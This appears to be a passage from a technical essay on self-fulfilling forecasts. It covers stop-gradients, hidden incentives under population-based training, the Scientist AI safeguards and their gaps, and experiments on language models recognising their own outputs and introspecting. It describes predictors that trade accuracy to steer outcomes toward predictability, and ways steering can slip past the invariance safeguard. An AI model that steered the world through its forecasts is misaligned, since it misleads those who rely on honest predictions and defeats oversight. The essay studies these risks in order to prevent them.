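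Meulemans and colleagues say their approach captures much of functional decision theory without supposing that a deterministic algorithm returns a different output. However, the agent must give every action a nonzero probability. For an action the agent is certain not to take, they take a limit as its probability shrinks to zero, but different ways of taking the limit can give different answers, and the agent never observes which is right. They prove that, for any deterministic policy, some set of beliefs makes that policy the agent's best response. A predictor could therefore keep returning 0.98 because it believes, without ever testing the belief, that a lower forecast would score worse.

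These results concern idealised agents that no computer could run exactly. The paper likens these agents to current foundation models, which also predict actions and observations together and estimate conditional probabilities more readily than the results of interventions. It leaves open whether ordinary training produces anything close to the Bayesian reasoning its theorems assume.

If the prior treats the agent's policy as independent of its environment, the agent behaves like a conventional one that ignores such similarities. A designer could try to impose this independence on a predictor, but it conflicts with a preference for simple explanations, because a universe with two copies of one program takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated programs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior favouring shorter descriptions always links an agent's policy to its environment.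 Independence may also make forecasts less accurate, because a predictor that ignores the match between its program and the lender's loses good evidence about what the lender will do.

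## What training varies, and what trained models do

A network can steer events without reasoning about its choice if its training favoured forecasts that steer them. Training changes a neural network's *weights*, the numbers inside it that determine its output on every input. The designer may define the score by a single register, such as the squared error of the number on the public screen. But each update to the weights changes the forecast everywhere those weights run, including at the lender if the lender installs each new version.

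If the lender still runs last month's weights, an update changes only the forecast on the screen, just as changing the program on the forecaster's machine would. In either case, the update also changes forecasts for other banks, because the same weights produce them.

We can't tell from any of this whether training rewards influence. That depends on whether an update reflects how a different forecast would have changed the outcome.

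### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), who first set out performative prediction as a machine-learning problem, distinguish two meanings of "the best model". Let θ be the model's weights and D(θ) the distribution of outcomes after deploying a model with those weights. They describe D(θ) as the result of a do-intervention that sets the weights to θ.

```
performatively optimal:  the θ that minimises   E[ loss(Z, θ) ],  with Z drawn from D(θ)
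performatively stable:   a θ* that minimises    E[ loss(Z, θ) ],  with Z drawn from D(θ*)
```

In the first line, the outcomes change as we try different weights, whereas in the second we keep the outcomes that θ* produced and ask whether other weights would have fitted them better. Retraining a stable model on those outcomes therefore does not change its weights.

Suppose that in the original bank example the lender always runs the current weights, and the operators score the published forecast against whether the bank fails. A forecast of q makes the chance of failure p = 0.1 + 0.8q. If each round of training holds the outcomes fixed, the best new forecast is p, so retraining repeats the earlier updates and converges on 0.5, where the expected squared error is 0.25.

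If training counts the effect of the forecast, it minimises something else. The expected squared error is p − 2pq + q², and substituting for p gives

0.1 + 0.6q − 0.6q².

The expected score is lowest, at 0.1, for forecasts of 0 and 1. The true chances of failure are then 0.1 and 0.9 respectively, so both forecasts are wrong by 0.1. The score is highest, and therefore worst, at 0.5, which is the only accurate forecast.

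Stable and optimal models aren't always this far apart. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the loss is strongly convex (it curves upwards at least as steeply as some parabola) and neither the loss nor the outcomes change too sharply, all stable and optimal models lie close together. They also prove that retraining converges to a stable model under similar conditions. But the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states that in general neither property implies the other. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) also points out that a convex loss doesn't guarantee a convex performative risk, which is the expected loss with the model's own effects included.

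The bank example shows why. Squared error is convex in the forecast q, but if the forecast's total influence on the chance of failure is b, the coefficient of q² in the expected error is 1 − 2b. When b exceeds one half, the expected error curves downwards and the best forecasts are at the extremes. If the screen is blank, only the lender's influence of 0.2 remains, and the expected error curves upwards. The stable forecast is then 0.125 and the optimal one is 0. A deliberating predictor reached the same two numbers by varying its register and its algorithm's result, respectively.

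### Stop-gradients

Most networks learn by gradient descent, which works out how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. For the bank, the slope of the expected error has two parts:

2(q − p) + (1 − 2q) × (change in p per unit change in q).

The first part measures how the fit changes if p is held fixed, and the second measures how the bank becomes easier or harder to predict. A *stop-gradient* is an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when computing the slope. Applying one to p removes the second part.

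At a forecast of 0.4, the chance of failure is 0.42, and the two parts pull in opposite directions.

| What the update counts | Slope of the expected error at 0.4 | What happens to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to fixed outcomes | −0.04 | Rises and settles at 0.5 |
| Fit, and influence through the screen | 0.08 | Falls to 0 |
| Fit, and influence through the screen and the lender | 0.12 | Falls to 0 |

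Starting above 0.5, the first update still leads to 0.5, while the other two lead to 1.

Treutlein and Hudson prove in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is self-consistent. A stop-gradient is a convention that programming libraries implement. Treutlein and Hudson note that it isn't a mathematical function, since no function returns its input unchanged and has a slope of zero everywhere.

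Training often has the effect of a stop-gradient even when nobody writes one into the code. In ordinary supervised learning, the outcome enters the loss as a recorded 0 or 1, and the code contains no formula for how the forecast affected it, so the update treats the outcome as fixed even when the forecast caused it. Treutlein and Hudson show that online training of this kind follows the stop-gradient slope on average.

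Reinforcement learning is different because it tries various outputs and favours those that scored well. Treutlein and Hudson give two examples that aim at the optimal forecast instead. Policy gradients adjust the probability of each output according to the score it earned, while Q-learning estimates a score for each output and picks the output with the highest estimate. The objective and the scoring rule can be the same as before.

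The last two rows of the table differ because of the lender's copy. Suppose that during training the forecaster's run and the lender's run each add their own random noise to the forecast, and a policy gradient credits only the noise on the screen. The lender's noise is independent of the screen's, so on average the update includes the screen's 0.6 but not the lender's 0.2. If the trainers instead compare whole sets of weights, each deployed both on the screen and at the lender, the comparison includes both effects. Training can therefore vary something close to the register or something close to the algorithm's result, depending on where it adds variation.

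A stop-gradient removes the reward for influencing the outcome, but the forecast still influences it, so the predictor doesn't produce a no-influence forecast. Where several self-consistent forecasts exist, the starting point and training details determine which one the predictor reaches. For the founder's startup, I expect a forecast near the unstable 0.8 to drift to 0.1 or 0.9.

Treutlein and Hudson also consider a stop-gradient inside a trained predictor's reasoning. A predictor trained on historical data may learn to match its report to its beliefs without ever learning to optimise outcomes, because optimising outcomes would not have helped on data it couldn't affect. They add that even if training sets the right incentives, the model may optimise something else on new questions.

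### How an outer loop brought the incentive back

A stop-gradient in one part of training doesn't constrain the other parts. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested what happens when a second process selects among learners. They call an incentive *hidden* when a learner behaves as if it weren't there, and they asked whether changing the training method alone could reveal such an incentive.

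The supervised test has no inputs and two random targets, both with mean zero, so the honest prediction for each is zero. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second target, the first target has no variance at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes the first target's variance from the error at the next step.

In a second test, an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by ½ in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −½. The designers instructed the agent to maximise only the current round's reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect.

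Ordinary gradient-based learners almost always behaved as intended in both tests. Krueger and colleagues then kept the loss the same but added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including their weights. With large populations, learners often sacrificed current performance to improve later rounds.

One reason is that the outer loop evaluated learners after several steps, by which time earlier sacrifices had paid off. But the effect also appeared when selection happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it enters the current round in a better position. This has the same structure as the case of the lender's copy, with the agent's past self in the copy's place. Selection acts on weights, and the same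 weights, or very similar ones, were also running in the previous round.

To separate the two explanations, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that rewards only the total over an interval. Cooperation then appeared only for intervals longer than one step. They also ran Q-learning with no outer loop, which leaves only the correlation between successive moves. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. Those runs started with one invented memory of defecting and a first state set to "cooperate". Without this contrived start, the agents always defected.

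Their remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the next learner gets the benefit of any sacrifice. It brought behaviour in both tests close to normal, except for up to 20% cooperation with a population of ten and selection at every step. It also eliminated the Q-learning failures.

It did not help in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. In the simulation, showing users an article raises their interest in similar ones, and users who dislike what they see come back less often. Among learners with over 60% accuracy, population-based training made predictions more accurate and changed users' interests faster and further than ordinary training did. It caused less change than ordinary training among less accurate learners. Krueger and colleagues built the feedback into the simulation, so their experiment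 shows that selection amplified it, not that recommenders in use have this problem.

The same thing could happen to the bank forecaster. Gradient descent on recorded outcomes pulls every candidate model towards 0.5. But if a company tries several candidates in different cities and keeps those with the lowest error, it will prefer a model that reports 0.3 (expected error 0.226) to one that reports 0.5 (expected error 0.25), even if nobody there knows that the forecasts affect the banks. Under the preferred model, the bank's true chance of failure is 0.34.

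Miller and colleagues later included such effects deliberately, designing algorithms that minimise performative risk directly. This suits a firm that wants low losses, but a designer of a disinterested predictor wants to avoid it. Heitzig cites the 2020 experiments in suggesting that a predictor free to choose among self-fulfilling answers might learn to favour those that make the world easier to predict. The experiments make this plausible, but they used very small learners and environments that obviously rewarded steering.

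### Two safeguards in the Scientist AI design

Bengio and colleagues (2026), whose predictor belongs to a design they call Scientist AI, try to rule out both the direct and the indirect route. They first bar any training signal from passing through deployed predictions. When a released forecast appears in a simulated chain of events during training, the update must not flow back through it into the predictor. The predictor must not be rewarded for the consequences of its released answers, whether actual, predicted or desired. This ban applies to the objective, the update rule and the choice among saved versions.

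The ban would rule out the company's contest between cities. Training may still penalise the predictor for wrong answers about the consequences of a release. If the operators later observe those consequences, they may include them as ordinary records in the dataset for a new training run.

Bengio and colleagues describe one way to build this. One part of the loss fits explanations to past data, and another fits predictions about the future to those explanations. A stop-gradient between them prevents the second part from changing the explanations. Without it, training might favour a theory of depositors because of the future it leads to rather than how well it fits the records. Bengio and colleagues haven't yet worked out whether this construction meets their second, more formal requirement.

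That requirement, *consequence-invariance*, concerns the predictor's answers to all questions at once. Imagine a shuffle σ that rearranges the possible futures, leaves the past alone, and keeps the prior probability of every event the same. One such shuffle turns every future coin flip from heads to tails and back. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle of this kind,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

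whenever both questions are ones it can answer. Relabelling futures that the prior treats alike must not change its answers. The Bayesian posterior passes, because it depends only on prior probabilities and past data, and no shuffle alters either.

A randomly initialised network will almost certainly fail to satisfy the symmetry, so Bengio and colleagues impose it on training rather than on every intermediate predictor. A sequence of updates and its shuffled version must be equally probable. A training process that rewarded predictors for bringing about one of two equally likely futures would break this rule, because swapping the futures would swap the rewards.

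#### A random walk that follows its forecast

In one worked example, a number z goes up or down by 1 at each step. The chance of going up equals the released forecast, limited to between ¼ and ¾. Every forecast in that range is therefore self-consistent, and accuracy doesn't favor one over another. A predictor with a hidden preference could use this freedom to steer z.

Suppose it wanted z to reach 5. It would forecast 0.75 whenever z was below 5 and 0.25 whenever z was above. Now apply a shuffle that mirrors the future, exchanging up with down both in the random noise and in the released forecasts. Bengio and colleagues assume that the prior over released forecasts is uniform, so this shuffle preserves the prior. Invariance then requires

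Q(up | z) = 1 − Q(up | −z).

A consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts 0.75 at z = 3 must forecast 0.25 at z = −3. The steering predictor forecasts 0.75 at both points because both are below 5, so no consequence-invariant predictor can follow its policy. If a consequence-invariant predictor pulls towards 5 on one side of zero, it must pull equally towards −5 on the other, and at zero it must forecast exactly ½.

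Bengio and colleagues state two limits. First, the mirror gives no protection against a target that it leaves in place. For example, forecasting 0.25 when the walk is above zero and 0.75 when it is below steers the walk back to zero and still satisfies the equation. Second, protection grows with the number of symmetries that map an event to distinct alternatives the predictor can be asked about, and the paper does not analyse how many such symmetries there are.

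I think the first limit matters for the kind of steering that squared error rewards. A predictor that forecasts 0.75 at every positive position, 0.25 at every negative one and ½ at zero also satisfies the equation. Its forecasts drive the walk away from zero and lower the expected squared error at each later step from 0.25 to 0.1875. The mirror symmetry rules out favoring up over down, but it still allows steering toward a more predictable walk. Ruling that out requires other symmetries or the ban on consequence-based training signals.

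In a variant, z moves around a ring and starts at a uniformly random position. Every rotation of the ring is then a symmetry, so an invariant predictor can't single out any position, including zero.

The original bank case is also symmetric, since the formula 0.1 + 0.8q is unchanged when failure is swapped with survival and each forecast q with 1 − q. If the prior favours neither q nor 1 − q, an invariant predictor that knows only that some number will reach the screen and the lender must put the chance of failure at 0.5. It can't report 0 or 1, even though those forecasts would score best.

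#### What the safeguards support

The paper's safety theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If the share is one in a million and the factor is 100, the bound is one in ten thousand. The safeguards are a reason to expect the factor to be small, but the theorem assumes a limit on it and doesn't prove one.

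Bengio and colleagues concede that consequence-invariance is hard to test from a predictor's behaviour and leave its exact relation to the ban on training signals for later work. The theorem covers only a single predictor, so it does not apply to a forecaster and a lender that run the same predictor.

### Whether language models recognise their own outputs

To exploit its influence, a predictor must somehow respond to the fact that an output is its own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) argues that the first stage of training a language model, on a fixed body of text, does not reward this, because the model's outputs do not change the text that comes next. Later training focuses on an assistant character's replies and often selects them for their results.

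Five instruction-trained models each read their own and the other four models' answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model had its lowest *entropy*, a measure of how spread out its probabilities for the next word are, on its own answers. The gap between its own answers and the others' was roughly zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats (a unit of entropy) for models with about 70 billion. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B had no such gap before its later training.

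Because OLMo-3 is an open model, researchers could check each stage of its training. The gap appeared after training on example replies, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Training on preferred and rejected replies extended it to text in other positions, and reinforcement learning widened it. The first two methods use replies that the model didn't write, so a model can learn to recognise its own output without training on it.

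Part of the explanation is that a model assigns high probability to its own words, and high-probability text makes it more confident about the next word. A copy's words should be just as probable, so this signal could hardly be used to distinguish the forecaster's screen from the lender's. The experiments also provide no evidence on whether a model uses the signal to make the world more predictable.

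#### Words placed in a model's output

An earlier experiment comes close to a register intervention. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) showed Anthropic's Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Lindsey then inserted a random word in place of the model's own answer, a technique called *prefilling*, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models typically replied that it was an accident.

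In a split causal graph, the inserted word is the imposed value of the output, and the word the model was about to produce is the natural value. The model's reply could come from comparing the two, or from rereading the sentence and judging that the inserted word didn't fit.

To find out, Lindsey repeated the trial but added the internal activity pattern for the inserted word to the model's processing of the original sentence. If the word was "bread", the model's earlier activity now contained the concept of bread. The model then often said it had intended the word, and sometimes invented a reason for it.

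Lindsey ran this on 50 pairs of sentences and words and measured how often the model disowned the word. In Claude Opus 4.1, adding the matching concept at a range of layers a little over halfway through the network made disowning significantly less common. Trials with an unrelated concept controlled for the disturbance itself. There was no similar effect when the matching concept was added only after the inserted word, which suggests that the model was using a record of its earlier activity and not just processing the text again. The change was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller in many other models.

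A predictor with this ability could detect that someone had overwritten its register if it could read the register afterwards. To keep the computation the same, an operator would then have to hide the overwritten value from it. Adding a concept instead changes the physical processing upstream of the output. This resembles a change to Salamon's "innards", since it alters one run without changing any other copy.

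Later studies have repeated a related experiment, in which the model has to report whether researchers have added a concept to its activity. In one version of Lindsey's test, Opus 4.1 detected 18% of 50 added concepts, and Anthropic's production models almost never reported one that wasn't there. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) replicated detection in large open models, but found that models often detected an anomaly without identifying the concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) found moderate detection rates with no false alarms, and traced the ability mostly to later training.

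These replications support the general claim that models have some access to their own earlier activity, but they don't repeat the test with inserted words. Asvin G. and Lindsey come closer to that test, finding that models can report when somebody has prefilled a reply. The mechanism behind those reports differs from the one that lowers entropy, and it operates only immediately before the model gives its verdict. Lindsey likewise suspects a collection of narrow mechanisms, and warns that the results depend on a few prompts and on interventions that models never encounter in training. These findings don't show that models have a general ability to tell imposed outputs from chosen ones.

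#### Newcomb problems put to language models

Models that recognise an output as their own may still differ in what they treat as depending on it. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published a set of questions for language models about Newcomb-like problems. Some questions, such as what a given theory recommends in a given case, have an answer that all decision theorists accept. Others concern what the model itself favours where theorists disagree.

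Preferences varied considerably between models, but each model was fairly consistent across different kinds of question. Models that did better on the questions with agreed answers also leaned more towards evidential decision theory, under which an agent treats its act as evidence about what similar agents do. A forecaster that reasoned this way could have the incentive to make the bank fail in the threshold example.

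The test measures what models say about stories, but a model can endorse taking one box without choosing its forecasts that way. The models were also chat assistants from 2024, and they were not scored for accuracy. By contrast, Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agents had no views on decision theory, but a third of them learned to act as if cooperating now made it more likely that they had cooperated before. A more informative test for predictors would score a model on forecasts that a copy of the model also acts on, and check whether its reports become less accurate as the copy's influence increases.
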